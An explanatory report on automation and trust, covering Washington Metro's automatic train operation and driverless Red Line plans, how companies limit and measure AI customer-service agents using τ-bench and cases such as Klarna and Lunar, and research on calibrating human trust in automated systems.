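Trains began to overrun their stopping points at stations almost at once. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) lists 133 overruns on the Red Line between the December restart and late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, reported in *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) that there had been about 220 by April, compared with 144 on the whole network in 2023.

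WMATA first suspected two buttons in the cab, one that stops ATO and one that cancels a station stop. It told operators never to press the second, and to press the first only if the train lost its programmed stop or was still going faster than 20 mph at a marker near the stopping point. Some of the overruns may therefore have happened because operators intervened when they should have left the system alone. An inspector arrived unannounced at a training class in February and confirmed that instructors were teaching the new rule.

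In April, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission advised against extending automatic train operation (ATO), but in May it agreed to its use on the Green and Yellow lines after checking software updates and other measures. Overruns on those lines were less frequent than they had initially been on the Red Line, but they rose again when ATO reached the Blue, Orange and Silver lines. The commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations and the Safety of the WMATA Rail* (2026) describes a "marked increase" in overruns as an unintended result of bringing ATO back. WMATA now downloads data from the train after each overrun to find out whether the train, the trackside equipment or the operator caused it.

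WMATA described the same period very differently. It reported no safety issues and no trains passing red signals under ATO in Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission treats overruns as a safety risk because a train could hit track workers, or passengers might be unable to reach the platform in an emergency. The commission's definition of a safety issue is more useful, since a safety programme should find problems before they injure anybody.

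Passengers also have shorter journeys. Railway Pro's *Washington restores ATO on entire metro network* reports that a trip from one end of the Red Line to the other is eight minutes faster. WMATA raised speed limits as part of the same programme, so not all of the saving is due to ATO.

### Unattended trains in late 2026

WMATA now wants to upgrade Washington's Red Line to GoA4. The plan covers 32 miles of track and 27 stations, with new signalling, converted trains and shoulder-high platform doors. WTOP's *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) puts the cost at $913 million, and WMATA hopes to get some of that from federal grants. The board backed the plan in April 2026, but WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Vision and Red Line Project* authorises spending only to complete the development phase. McMurray reports that trains could run without anyone in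 the cab from 2033 at the earliest.

Many other cities are further ahead. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) maps 39 cities with GoA3 or GoA4 lines, including Paris, Singapore, Dubai and São Paulo. The map shows only a selection and includes lines still in development, so 39 is not a count of unattended metros. Copenhagen's metro already runs at GoA4, and Madrid plans to move from GoA2 to GoA4 by July 2027.

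The United States has few such lines. Honolulu opened an unattended elevated railway in 2023 that will be 19 miles long when complete. Detroit and Miami have had small driverless systems since the 1980s, and many airports run them between terminals. Los Angeles is planning an automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains, with shorter, more frequent trains than its existing subway. An environmental review is under way. Jacksonville is about to halt its driverless Skyway indefinitely because of budget cuts.

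Supporters argue that railways should be easier to automate than roads, where robotaxis already operate, and that lower labour costs will eventually repay the investment. They also argue that automation is safer. Vance Tsuda, the project director in Honolulu, told McMurray that a person is far more likely than a machine to miss an open door and send the train off, and that automation had caused no crashes or injuries there. That is a good record, but it comes from the project's own director and covers three years on one new line designed for automation. Washington has to fit the same technology into a railway from the 1970s.

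John Samuelsen, a former New York subway worker who leads the Transport Workers Union, calls automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen". His main objection is that passengers on a stopped train would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. The objection doesn't depend on a union leader's interest in protecting jobs. It also holds even if Tsuda is right, because a train with a system that closes doors better than people do can still have nobody on board to lead passengers along a tunnel.

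Platform doors keep people off the track at stations, where eight people died in 2025 and ten more by July 2026, according to WMATA's figures. They do not help when a train has stopped between stations.

Running at GoA3 would address much of Samuelsen's objection and give passengers the arrangement that the European survey participants chose most often, but it would also use up much of the labour savings. The five experts from other railways who reviewed Washington's plan supported aiming for GoA4, but advised WMATA to work out which new roles and skills this would require, plan the training and keep talking to its staff. Clarke says the Metro will still need people to maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies. How quickly those people arrive will matter a great deal to passengers in a stopped train.

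## Handing over customer enquiries

A failed customer enquiry can go unnoticed by the company, unlike a driverless train that stops in a tunnel. In the company's records, a customer who gives up and closes the chat window looks much the same as one whose problem the automated agent has solved. A company can therefore hand over most of its enquiries without learning how many customers it has helped.

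### From complaint to refund

Many service agents now run on a language model, which by itself can only write text. To let it act, developers give it a list of functions in the company's software and describe what each one does and what information it needs. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about transaction T1001. The model writes a structured request that names the function for checking payments and includes the transaction number. Ordinary software runs the function and returns "Paid", and the model turns that into a reply.

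A refund takes several of these requests. When a customer reports a broken lamp, the agent has to:

1. identify the customer and find the order
2. find the part of the refund policy that applies
3. choose an action, such as a refund, a replacement or a refusal
4. carry it out through the company's software
5. close the case or escalate it.

A mistake at one step can spoil the later ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of service agents, includes a simulated customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent has to notice the rule, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts,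 and return only the bottle. If it makes the exchange before checking the policy, it can no longer return the bottle.

### Where companies set limits

A company can limit the agent at each step. The limits below are examples for the online shop.

| Step | Limit | When the agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | No order details until the customer's information matches | Two failed attempts |
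| Find the policy | Answers only from approved documents | No rule fits, or two rules conflict |
| Choose an action | Staff handle injuries, threats of legal action and suspected fraud | The customer raises one of these topics |
| Act | Refunds of up to 50 euros, and the customer confirms first | The refund is above the cap, or the software returns an error |
| Close | The customer can reopen the case | The customer asks for a person |

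It matters whether the company writes a limit into the agent's instructions or builds it into the software. Yao and colleagues' test includes both kinds. The software rejects any charge to a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on the passenger's membership and cabin class, is only in the instructions. The agent enters how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the software accepts the number even if it is wrong.

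The shop should put its 50-euro cap in the payment function, because a cap in the instructions works only as long as the model follows them, and some customers will try to talk it into an exception. A cap in the software still doesn't limit what the agent promises, which can also be expensive. For example, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

Most of the escalation rules in the table are designed to work even if the agent doesn't detect its own mistakes, because it can be confident when it is wrong. For example, a 2,000-euro refund is above the cap however confident the agent is. Companies can also have the agent escalate when it is unsure, but they shouldn't rely on that rule alone.

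Counting failed attempts is especially useful on the telephone. Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench*, a newer version of its test, describes a caller who spells out a confirmation code. The agent mishears one letter and can't identify her. Another caller answers "yes" to a question about cancelling, but the agent can't hear it over background noise and keeps asking. A person should take over both calls after the second or third failed attempt, with a record of the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

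### Asking the customer to confirm

Confirmation lets the customer catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. It also adds a step to every enquiry, so companies might worry that customers will find it annoying.

Hennekeuser and colleagues asked employed people in Germany to use a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, while the other first showed the details and asked for approval. Participants then rated the chatbot on trust, their own autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The analysis covered 462 people, 233 with the automatic version and 229 with the confirming one.

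The version had a small, barely significant effect on the five ratings taken together (p = 0.047). After correction for the number of tests, it had no significant effect on any single rating, and the adjusted p-value for trust was 1.000. Age did predict how transparent and useful people found the chatbot.

Asking for confirmation doesn't seem to make people trust a chatbot much more, but it doesn't seem to put them off either. The participants had little reason to care, since the trip was fictional and they received two euros whichever version they used. People might feel differently if a chatbot had just cancelled their real flight. The study also measured opinions, not whether confirmation prevented mistakes, which is the main reason to ask for it. A shop could reasonably require confirmation before its chatbot cancels an order, which may be hard to undo, but not before it looks one up.

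This limit is weaker than it looks. In the confirming version, the software held back the request until the model reported that the user had approved it, so the model still had to judge whether the user's answer meant yes.

### A customer who did not choose the agent

The shop and the customer both place trust in the agent, but only the shop has delegated work to it in the organisational sense. The shop chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. A customer who buys a lamp doesn't choose the agent. She has already paid by the time she deals with the agent, and it may be her only way to reach the shop.

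The shop's and the customer's interests coincide in easy cases, because a quick, justified refund pleases the customer and saves staff time. They diverge when a claim is doubtful. If the agent wrongly refuses a 40-euro refund, the shop keeps the customer's money and loses nothing unless she complains or takes her business elsewhere. A shop that counts only its own losses will therefore worry more about giving too many refunds than too few.

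They also disagree about access to staff, which costs the shop money but is the customer's best protection against a bad decision. After the head of the payment company Klarna described human help as a "VIP experience", ITPro worried that customers might end up paying to speak to a person. Klarna had not said it would charge for this, but the worry is reasonable because a company that has made staff scarce can charge customers to reach them.

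Customers may soon have agents of their own. On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), the assistant finds and buys products and handles returns. A customer who uses it to send back a lamp has at least chosen to delegate, but she still depends on a company with its own interests, because Klarna also provides the payment.

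### Cases closed and problems solved

Companies usually report the share of cases that end without involving a member of staff. This share is easy to measure and closely related to staff costs, but it combines customers who got what they needed with those who gave up, misunderstood a wrong answer or phoned the next day.

Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, reports that 80% of customer sessions at the Nordic digital bank Lunar end without escalation to a person, and that 70% of those get the top rating in the bank's own surveys. Even if every customer had given a rating, these top-rated sessions would make up 56% of all sessions. In the other 24% that ended without escalation, an unknown number of customers left without a solution.

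Lunar's technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says the ratings are higher than when people answered everything. That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the AI because its figure leaves out the cases it escalated, while the earlier ratings included the hard questions. As in the shop's trial of its refund agent, a fair comparison would need staff to answer a random sample of the easier questions.

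In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant.

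The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week and still leave staff busier if customers make 3,000 more than before. To decide how many people it needs, a bank has to measure the work left for staff, including how long each call takes, rather than the work the bot has done.

### Klarna's assistant after almost three years

Klarna's deployment is the best known, and it has lasted. In early 2024 Klarna announced that its new assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents.

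In May 2025, Klarna seemed to change its mind. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost in its decisions and that quality had suffered. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was hiring so that customers could always speak to a person. It was testing remote workers who could log in when they liked, and hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

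Several outlets called this a reversal, including Outsource Accelerator in *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*. Siemiatkowski told the newsletter Big Technology that such headlines were wrong. By his account, the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. It could also explain why Klarna had turned somebody down for certain services, which it couldn't do at first.

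The figures support him on this point, since the assistant still handled about two-thirds of chats. Klarna had kept the AI in place and improved the fallback by promising that a person would be available, which suggests that customers had found it too hard to reach one.

The claims about how many people the assistant replaces are harder to interpret. In 2024, 2.3 million conversations were said to equal the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations each per month. In 2025, 1.3 million errands were said to equal the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 each. Perhaps an errand can take several conversations, or the cases had become more difficult. Either way, the rise from 700 to 800 doesn't mean the assistant was handling more enquiries. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts the figure at more than 850 agents for early 2026.

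Klarna also told Big Technology that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are a better measure than closed cases because a customer with an unsolved problem often comes back, but this measure leaves out customers who give up. A company could find them by contacting a random sample of customers a week later, including people who left in the middle of a chat, and asking whether they still have the problem.

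In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said that AI answers the easy questions and people provide the "VIP experience". CX Dive reports that he still planned to reduce the company's headcount and its use of outsourcing in the long term. CX Today described a similar arrangement in July. Klarna's policy has therefore changed less than the headlines suggest. The company gives most of the routine work to AI but keeps changing who does the rest.

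### The same request eight times

A company can't learn much about an agent from one successful demonstration, because a language model may respond differently when the same customer asks the same thing again. The τ-bench tests measure this variation. Another language model plays the customer, following a script, and the agent talks to this simulated customer and changes orders in a simulated database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain the necessary information.

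Yao and colleagues call their measure of consistency pass^k: the chance that the agent succeeds on all of k independent tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeds on each try with probability p, its chance of succeeding on all k is p^k. For 90% and eight tries, this is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agent that is right nine times out of ten therefore has only a 43% chance of being right eight times in a row.

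To estimate this, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of the possible groups of k tries contains no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With ten tries and nine successes, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the task scores 0.2. With ten successes it scores 1, and with eight it scores about 0.02. Repeating the whole exercise many times with an agent that is 90% reliable would give an average of 0.43.

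Each customer still has a 90% chance of a correct result. The lower figure matters to a company that wants to treat customers with the same problem alike. Dishonest customers can also benefit from repeated attempts, because they need only one success. If an agent wrongly pays 10% of false claims and the shop doesn't notice repeated attempts, someone who tries eight times has a 57% chance of getting money at least once.

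A model's consistency depends on how its failures are spread across tasks, as well as on its average score. In 2024, the language model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of tries in the retail test. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight tries at a task only 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A company can find the types of enquiry that cause trouble and give them to staff, which it couldn't do if failures were spread evenly.

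Models have improved a lot since then, though much less on some tests than on others. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists the best model at 99.3% on technical support for telephone customers. The banking test is much harder because the agent must search 698 internal documents and may have to learn from them which functions it needs. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the right documents. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Sierra reports that the best score in spoken conversations rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models.

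These are success rates for single tries. The table shows what they would imply for eight tries if all tasks in a test were equally hard.

| Test | Best score on one try | All eight tries, if tasks are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 99.3% | 95% |
| Voice | 67% | 4% |
| Banking | 51.3% | 0.5% |

The real figures for eight tries are probably higher, as they were for GPT-4o, but they can't exceed the score on one try. Even if they equalled it, the best model would fail almost half of the banking tasks. A bank could still use the model for the other tasks if it could identify them in advance.

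The tests also have faults. An agent can pass without asking for the customer's confirmation, even where the policy requires it, because the test mainly checks the final database. Sierra has also had to correct expected answers that were wrong, partly after an audit by Amazon. Most importantly, simulated customers may not behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable substitutes for them, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines the difference using 165 of the airline and retail tasks. A good score is a reason to start a trial with a company's own customers, but not a substitute for that trial.

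### The work left to staff

Staff keep the escalated cases, but they may have to handle them in a new way. At L'Oréal, issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), she now types an instruction and AI tools carry out the steps, and case handling time has fallen by 64%. The adviser still decides whether the customer should get a discount, and the tools only issue it. Research on AI that suggests replies to staff found that novices gained most, which raises the question of what they learn from using it.

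Mitchell (2026) reports in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that Klarna has also changed who handles enquiries, by inviting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home. They already know the product from using it, but it is less clear whether occasional workers can handle the hardest cases, which now make up more of the job.

Experienced staff may be asked to improve the system that takes over their enquiries. Čaić, Ciuchita and Chiorazzo studied this at a large European maker of heating and ventilation equipment for a chapter of *Humane Autonomous Technology* (2024), edited by Rousi, von Koskull and Roto. They interviewed five employees and four business customers about a chatbot that explains alarms and fault codes. When the chatbot can't help, it directs the user to the nearest sales and service contact.

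The employees saw themselves as the experts and had little use for the chatbot. One said he already knew what was in it. Employees and customers both tended to recommend it to less experienced people, such as farmers or basic service engineers. The customers wanted human help with difficult problems, and one spoke of the "little extra 10%" that real experts have. They also liked getting an answer at once instead of searching through thick manuals, and one valued an answer that didn't depend on which employee picked up the phone.

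The customers cared more about competence than friendliness. Similarly, Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing trust requirements* that reliability most influenced whether employees would adopt a chatbot for personnel questions. Both studies were small and concerned people at work. A customer with a broken lamp may want sympathy as well as a refund, but probably would not accept sympathy alone.

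Employees at the equipment maker were also becoming what Čaić and colleagues call content curators. They checked the chatbot's information, added technical detail and worked out how customers would phrase their questions. One employee wrote down callers' questions and sent them to the team improving the chatbot, so that the chatbot could answer them next time.

Čaić and colleagues see a dilemma for employees. The employees expected the chatbot to take the simple calls and leave them more time for complicated ones, but teaching it could weaken their own position as the people who know the answers. The dilemma is mostly the researchers' interpretation. The employees they quote seem more doubtful that the chatbot is good enough for them than afraid it will replace them. With nine interviews at one company, the study can't show how common either attitude is.

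One employee said that somebody had to look after the chatbot's quality or customers would become frustrated, and that this would take resources. Companies can easily forget to staff this job. If they cut their service team as soon as the number of calls falls, they may lose the people who could have done it.

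## Matching trust to what the system can do

A company that cuts its service team as soon as calls decrease is trusting its chatbot more than the evidence justifies. The opposite mistake, trusting a system too little, attracts less attention because it looks prudent. A team leader who still checks every refund after a year of nearly perfect results is spending money to prevent errors that rarely happen.

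### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Undertrust is a clearer word for the second, because a person can trust a system quite a lot and still trust it less than its abilities justify.

Overtrust leads people to rely on a system when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. Undertrust leads people to refuse help they could use, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers.

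Trust can also match a system's average performance but be wrong for each type of task. Suppose the refund agent gets 99% of lamp claims right and 81% of sofa claims, but the team leader expects 90% for both. She will check too many lamp claims and too few sofa claims. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" to mean how far it applies to a particular part or function instead of the whole system. The team leader's trust is about right for the agent overall, but it has too little resolution and specificity.

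People trust automation both too little and too much. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), they often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and its first errors disappoint them. They also rely on poor automation to save their attention for other tasks. The paper cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. This threshold can only be a rule of thumb, because an aid that is right 75% of the time might help a newcomer who would otherwise guess but would hinder a clerk who is right 98% of the time.

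### Experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant

Research on how faults affect trust began with people running a simulated dairy. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two such experiments. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and described how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator controls the heating by hand, and can either set the pump's speed or leave it to an automatic controller.

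The experimenters could then set the pump to deliver exactly the flow requested, always too much, or an amount that varied at random. They could falsify the pump's display in the same ways, so an operator might have a good pump with a bad display or the reverse.

Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. If people treat a refund agent similarly, a team leader who catches it misreading photographs may start to doubt its arithmetic too, but will probably keep trusting the courier's tracking system. The operators used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they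 monitored it.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) followed trust over time in four experiments with a similar plant. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, in which participants made orange juice in 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. The effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials.

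A later model by Gao and Lee, which the same review presents, expresses this inertia simply. Leaving out random variation, trust after trial n is

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + sB(n)

where B(n) is how capable the system seems on that trial, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust changes. Suppose s is 0.3 and an operator's trust is 8. One bad trial, on which the system seems to deserve a 2, lowers her trust to 6.2. Four good trials at 8 then bring it back only to about 7.6. Her trust lags behind the system, so she overtrusts it just after it gets worse and undertrusts it just after somebody repairs it.

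In practice, trust can recover more slowly than the model implies. An operator who is running the pump by hand no longer sees how well the automatic controller would run it, so she has no good trials to learn from.

Trust alone didn't determine whether people used the automation, because they also considered how well they could do the job themselves. In Gao and Lee's model, the preference for automatic control is

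trust − self-confidence

If two clerks both rate their trust in the refund agent at 7 out of 10, an experienced one who rates her confidence in herself at 9 will settle the claim by hand, while a new one who rates hers at 4 will leave it to the agent. In John Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used three automatic controllers. These figures are unusually high for a study of behaviour, though they partly reflect the individual biases.

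Staff who reject a good system may do so because they overrate their own ability, so a manager shouldn't assume that they think badly of the system. Staff may also rely heavily on a mediocre system because they doubt that they could do better. In that case, improving their skills would change their behaviour more than improving the system would.

Jieun Lee repeated the 1996 experiment with twelve male students in Japan. Three let the plant crash, leaving nine for the analysis. These nine kept the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original. Trust still correlated with use of the automatic mode, but only at 0.31. Three participants always ran the pump by hand and three never did, so habit or preference seems to have mattered at least as much as the faults.

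The faults also did less damage to trust. Trust was about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and about 75 with one whose error varied randomly, but errors in the pump itself had no significant overall effect. Nine of the twelve students said in interviews afterwards that they had known something was wrong but couldn't tell the pump's errors from the display's, so they couldn't match their trust to the faults.

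Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published the replication as *Revisiting human-machine trust*. They emphasise another difference from the original study. Participants' early trust in the replication depended on dependability, or how far they could count on the pump to do its job, whereas in the original it depended mostly on faith that the machine would cope with future situations. This difference deserves little weight, because the replication had nine participants and their ratings of these qualities rose and fell together. The large increase in the use of automation is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. The students had grown up with automation, lived in another country, used somewhat different pump settings and found manual control difficult.

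### When the partner seems to be a person

The link between trust and use may hold only for machines. Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018), in *Delegation of a task to a partner*, asked 41 university students to keep a circle on a winding line that scrolled down a screen. At any moment the students could steer the circle themselves or hand control to a partner. Some believed the partner was an automatic system and others believed it was another student in the room, but it was the same program in both cases.

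The experimenters varied how well the student and the partner could steer in each of 25 trials, so the sensible choice kept changing. Afterwards the students rated their trust in the partner. The analysis covered 20 people in each group.

| | Partner described as a machine | Partner described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 6.00 |
| Average share of time delegated | 42% | 51% |
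| Correlation between trust and delegation | 0.52 (significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that trust guides delegation to machines but not to people. They did not test whether the two correlations differ, and with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.2). An earlier pasteurisation experiment with a simulated human operator had a result in the same direction, which makes the conclusion more plausible than it would be from this study of 40 students alone.

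The evidence is stronger that people respond more sharply to a machine's performance than to a person's. According to the fitted curves, when the partner was at its worst and the student at their best, students delegated to the supposed machine about 12% of the time and to the supposed person about 27%. Three students in the human group wrote that they had tried to divide the work equally, while nobody in the machine group mentioned fairness. Students therefore trusted the "machine" less but delegated to it more sensibly. If a company gives its software a human name and manner, people may delegate to it less sensibly.

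### Signallers and automatic route setting

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied British railway signallers who had each worked with Automated Route Setting for at least five years. Students in a laboratory, by contrast, have known the system they are using for a few hours and lose nothing if it fails.

The software does not indicate which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off completely or for one stretch of track, or they can set a route before it does. They usually let it run and step in briefly.

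Balfe and colleagues chose eight workstations in four signalling centres, in two groups of four that each made similar demands. A researcher sat at each workstation from 4.30 to 6 pm on three afternoons and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all men, three of whom were observed twice by chance. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about the software, such as "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale.

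| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with no other activity | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning, such as consulting the timetable | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating about current trains | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

Signallers at the same workstation at the same time of day with the same timetable could spend their time very differently. One didn't use the software at all. The longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes, so even the signallers with the most quiet time were still watching their trains.

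The signallers also varied how they monitored. Sometimes they sat up and scanned the screens, often just before or after intervening. They spent slightly more time sitting back and watching. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this relaxed watching is a sensible way to save effort, since signallers often intervened after a period of it.

To compare behaviour with trust, the researchers ranked the signallers at each workstation against one another. They excluded repeat observations and two observations with significant disruption, leaving 19 signallers. On seven of the 19 statements, the eight who intervened least gave higher ratings than the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted the software more, better understood how it works and why it makes its decisions, and found it more reliable and predictable. Signallers with more quiet time found it easier to understand what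 the software does and were more confident in its decisions when they were unsure themselves.

Signallers' monitoring of the automation did not differ with their trust in it, whereas people in the pasteurisation experiments watched the automation more when they trusted it less. Signallers may regard watching as part of the job whatever they think of the software. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

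Balfe and colleagues compared 19 statements across three behaviours, making 57 tests. About three would be significant by chance, and they found nine. However, they report no correction for the number of tests, and none of the nine would remain significant after a strict one. The differences between signallers also did not always reflect stable habits. One man intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although the trains ran smoothly on both days.

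The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand the software may see less need to intervene, or those who intervene constantly may seldom see what the software would have done, and so never learn how it decides. The researchers didn't judge whether each intervention was a good one, so the study doesn't show whether the trusting or the wary signallers were better calibrated.

### Why understanding may matter more than reliability

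Balfe and colleagues found that the groups of signallers did not differ in how competent they thought the software was, although competence had been the strongest factor in laboratory studies. Experimenters vary the automation's competence a great deal, whereas a railway removes the worst faults before its signallers see the software. The signallers all agreed that it performs well under normal conditions, so their views of its competence can't explain why they behaved differently.

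Overseers differ in how well they understand a system, and a better understanding helps them deal with the errors that remain. A signaller who knows how the software orders trains can predict when it will let a slow freight train out ahead of an express, so she can intervene then and otherwise leave it alone. A signaller who knows only that the software is usually right cannot tell when to intervene.

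The signallers' overall trust was about neutral, and they strongly disagreed that the software works well during disruption. This may be an accurate view of software that does well on ordinary days but badly on difficult ones. Reliability still matters, because signallers would switch off software that was often wrong, and they would understand why they had done so.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

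Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, with behaviour such as how long people leave a system switched on, and with physical signals such as eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that questionnaire ratings and behaviour are usually positively correlated, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. Workload and risk also affect whether people use a system. A signaller may trust the software and still set a route by hand because a mistake could have serious consequences.

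A common short questionnaire follows directly from the pasteurisation experiments. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants rated from 0 to 10 their trust in a face-matching system and their confidence in their own ability, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. The method is quick and predicts whether someone will do the job or delegate it. But a person who answers 9 and 8 gets the same score as one who answers 3 and 2, even though the second person has little confidence in either the system or themselves and needs help from elsewhere.

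Survey answers about a system can also reflect general goodwill towards it. Signallers who rarely intervened were more likely to agree that the route-setting software gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it doesn't show which route it will set. They may have learned to predict what it will do, or they may rate everything about it more favourably.

Measuring calibration requires knowing whether the system was right, which ratings and usage figures leave out. A shop would have to work out the correct decision for each refund in a sample, then count the wrong refunds that the team leader approved and the correct ones that she stopped. If she approves 95% of all refunds, she is well calibrated only if the 5% she stops contain most of the errors.

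### Why experience cannot reveal rare failures

Even an attentive person with a perfect memory may not see enough failures to judge a reliable system. Suppose a signaller has worked 1,000 shifts, about four and a half years' work, without once seeing the software fail in some particular serious way. If the chance of such a failure is p per shift, and shifts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

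(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.003, or 0.3% per shift. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of shifts.

A failure rate of 0.3% per shift would mean a failure about every year and a half for one signaller, and almost one a day for a railway with 300 such shifts a day. The signaller would need to see about 300,000 shifts without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 100,000, which would take her more than 1,300 years.

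Chance may also lead signallers to disagree about the software, even if all of them have paid equal attention to it. If the true failure rate is 0.1% per shift, then after 1,000 shifts each, about 37% of them will have seen no failures, 37% one, and 26% more than one.

By pooling everyone's records, the railway can judge the system better than any individual can. With 300 shifts a day, it would have records of 300,000 shifts in less than three years. But pooling works only if the shifts are comparable. A software update or a new timetable can make old records a poor guide, and even a thousand days of records from mild weather are little help in predicting how the system will perform in heavy snow.

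### Ways to improve the match

Since people can't learn about rare failures from ordinary work, the organisation has to inform them in other ways. The simplest is to show what the system is about to do. If the route-setting display marked the freight train's route a minute in advance, the signaller could see the conflict with the express without knowing why the software chose that route. The signallers' ratings are consistent with this idea, but Balfe and colleagues didn't test it, because they didn't change the display.

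It is less certain that showing the system's reasons also helps. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that people can still struggle to reconstruct an AI system's reasoning even when it explains itself, and that explanations leave them passively approving its answers.

Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. In experiments on AI advice, people who received explanations have often accepted more of the advice, including the wrong advice. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed refunds are right. Without explanations, the team leader approves 80 of the right ones and stops 6 of the 10 wrong ones. With fluent explanations, she approves 84 of the right ones but stops only 2 of the wrong ones. She approves 92 refunds instead of 84, and would probably say that she trusts the agent more. She makes 86 correct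 decisions in both cases, but with explanations she approves 8 wrong refunds instead of 4.

But the kind of explanation matters. Dettling and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) on explanations that anticipate a person's likely misconception and explain how it differs from the AI's answer. Such explanations can improve people's own decision-making skills. The refund agent, for example, might explain why a crack that looks like damage in transit is probably a manufacturing fault.

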